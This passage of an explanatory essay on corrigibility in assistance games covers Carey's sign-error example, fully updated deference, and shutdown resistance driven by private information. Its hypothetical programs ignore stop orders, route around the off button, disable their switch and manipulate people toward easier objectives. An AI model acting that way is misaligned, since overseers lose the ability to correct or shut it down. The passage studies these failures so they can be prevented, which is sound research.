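The slope measures how quickly the chance of permission rises as the action gets better. An override is a decision against what the program would otherwise have done. More uncertainty strengthens the incentive, but making the program more uncertain than the evidence justifies makes it less useful, and this loss is larger when the program has more actions to choose from.

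Sometimes the program should ignore the overseer. The paper's example is a self-driving car that shouldn't offer an off switch to the unaccompanied toddler it is taking to preschool.

### When the program's model is wrong

The calculation uses the program's own beliefs, but people usually want an off switch in case those beliefs are wrong. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives an example in which a single sign error makes them wrong. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to the human, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, while a safe action is worth 1. In one system in ten, a programming mistake changes the minus to a plus.

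When θ is 1, the risky action is worth −50, but the faulty system values it at 54. When θ is 0, it values the action at 2. Either way, the system rates the risky action above stopping, so it treats an order to stop as a human mistake and continues. This happens in 5% of cases and causes an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the highest possible gain of 2, so no way of giving orders makes the system worth using.

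If the system is hard-coded to obey the order, the human can request the safe action and then a shutdown. This earns 1 in the 90% of cases without the fault and 0 in the rest, or 0.9 on average. But if a faulty system can take a route that avoids the button, it does. Compensation may not prevent this, because if the designers give it only when the system reaches the button, even a tiny gain from the other route is enough to make the system avoid the button. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on one small, verified module, and not on the entire prior and reward function being correct.

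A wrong set of candidate objectives can be as harmful as an objective with the wrong sign. Soares and colleagues imagine a program designed to maximise people's internal satisfaction and uncertain only about what satisfies them. It would learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but would resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

Eliezer Yudkowsky has called a related difficulty the problem of fully updated deference. A program defers because it expects to learn something from the human's decision. Once it has learned everything it believes the human can tell it, it no longer has that reason to defer, even if its conclusion is wrong. The program may also have a better source of information than the human. In the example above, suppose it could disable its switch, study the overseer's records and learn for certain whether the action is good, and that doing so would reduce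 the value of the outcome by 1. That option is worth 6 − 1 = 5, compared with 3.2 for deferring to the fallible overseer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists the lack of such a source among the conditions for their result.

Defenders of assistance games can point out that a human would want a program with correct beliefs to ignore a mistaken order, as in the toddler's case. But people outside the program can't easily tell that case from Carey's, since in both the program is confident and disregards an order. A better defense is to look for errors in the model. Milli and colleagues suggested in 2017 that a program should start by obeying every order, then check how well its model predicts the orders it received. Carey objects that such a check covers only some errors, and that people still can't correct the program when its model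 has one of the others.

Everitt and colleagues suggest combining two designs, so that the program infers its objective from people but ignores possible future changes to the inference procedure when it plans. If the inference goes wrong, the user can replace it with a fixed reward function, and the program has no reason to prevent the replacement. This seems the most promising of the replies because it doesn't require the prior to be right. It still needs the conditions that apply to ignoring an edit, and it gives the program no reason to keep the replacement mechanism working.

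Even a correct model of the human may not be enough to make a program accept shutdown if the program knows things the human doesn't. *The Oversight Game* reports a 2025 result by Garber and colleagues that private information can lead a program with the right aims to resist shutdown. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a program in an assistance game respects shutdown requests under four conditions, including that the program knows everything the human has observed and that the human never requests an unnecessary shutdown.

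### What people still write by hand

If the program infers the reward, the designer no longer has to choose a number like −100 for the tiger's door, but still has to supply the features that rewards can depend on, the set of candidate rewards, the prior over them and the rule for acting under uncertainty. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains that in inverse reward design, the program also needs the set of reward functions the designer could have written and how a planner would have behaved under each.

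The designer must also specify how people's words and actions depend on what they want. Everitt and colleagues point out that the program can't learn this from its own data, because it never observes the true reward and so can't check its interpretation. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that if the program assumes people always act optimally, its inference tolerates no error in that assumption. If it instead assumes that people choose better actions more often, following a standard formula, it can have the amount of randomness wrong and still recover how the person ranks all policies, but it tolerates no other error.

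*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) warns that a program that learns from amendments to its objective has an incentive to manipulate people into giving it one that is easier to satisfy. Everitt and colleagues describe a remedy in which the program pursues the objective people would have given it if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy. Somebody has to write that policy, and the program may ignore a real correction if people wouldn't have made it under that policy.

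An auditor has to check a program's model of its human overseer as carefully as its reward. Suppose a program assigns a 90% probability to an action being worth +10 and a 10% probability to its being worth −20, and the overseer tells it to stop. If the designer has set the overseer's error rate to 0.1, the order lowers the probability that the action is good to 0.5. The action is then worth −5, and the program stops. If the designer has set the error rate to 0.2, the probability falls to 0.69, the action is still worth about 0.8, and the program continues.
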